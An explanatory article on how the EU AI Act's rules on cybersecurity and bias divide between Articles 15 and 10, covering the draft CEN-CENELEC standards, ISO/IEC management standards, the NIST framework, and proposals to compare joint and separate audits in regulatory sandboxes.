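Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while Article 10 covers the quality of training data and possible bias in it. Article 15 requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and to protect the systems against poisoned data, altered inputs and attacks on confidential information.

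The division is not complete. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. But it does not itself require providers to declare accuracy by group. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in Article 15's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

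Subjects covered in the same article may still need separate tests. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists separate evidence for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the detailed specifications, and have given them to different working groups.

| Standard | Subject | Working group | Status |
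|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 2 | Draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 5 | Draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 3 | Draft, November 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* sets out one process for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, feeds its results into that process instead of creating a second one. It covers events that should trigger new tests and recommends including AI in a company's existing system for managing information security. It also states that it does not replace requirements on data governance or fundamental rights.

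This arrangement is close to the division in the steps above, with shared management and separate technical methods. However, the drafts differ in whose risks they cover. A note in the cybersecurity draft describes risk as the potential for threats to harm an organisation, although its introduction also mentions harm to people's rights. The risk management draft says it is not meant for risks that organisations face. A company that copied its cybersecurity ratings unchanged into the common process could therefore rank a threat to its own business above discrimination against applicants.

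The bias standard covers problems in both data and models. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, says this includes bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system. Depending on the final text, companies could have a large say in what counts as bias. *Standardised bias?* discusses whether leaving questions of fundamental rights to standards bodies is feasible or legitimate.

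A presentation published by the Council of the EU in 2025 listed cybersecurity among the "foundational" standards and bias among those that supplement them. This grouping may just reflect the order in which the documents depend on each other, but it could also influence which work companies do first.

Providers will have a legal incentive to follow the final standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will review each one and, if it accurately reflects the law, submit it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow a listed standard can presume that they meet the requirements it covers. Since prEN 18282 covers only cybersecurity, following it would not let a provider presume that it meets the requirements on bias.

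### Management standards and joint audits

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 does the same for information security. The two standards share a basic structure, so a company can already use one set of procedures for internal audits, staff training and management reviews. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, also lists ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and a separate technical specification on treating unwanted bias. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but it doesn't show that a particular hiring tool is fair or secure.

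The US NIST AI Risk Management Framework lists both security and the management of harmful bias as characteristics of trustworthy AI. It is voluntary and lets companies choose their own tests and limits. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and that there are no agreed procedures for auditing AI security. Fairness auditors who want to borrow security's methods therefore have no agreed AI version to adopt.

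There is very little evidence from organisations that run joint audits. In *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, announced a service that combines safety and security methods. The company evaluates the risks specific to each AI system and decides what protections the system needs, but the announcement does not describe an audit for discrimination. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of joint and separate audits of the same system, so there are no figures for how much time shared procedures save or how many more faults they find.

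The EU may be a good place to make that comparison. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that by August 2027 each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI systems under official supervision. The authorities will help identify risks to fundamental rights, health and safety, and must involve data protection regulators when a test uses personal data. Each company can then get a report on the results to use as evidence of compliance. The authorities could run separate fairness and security audits on some hiring tools and joint audits on others, then compare the cost and the faults found.
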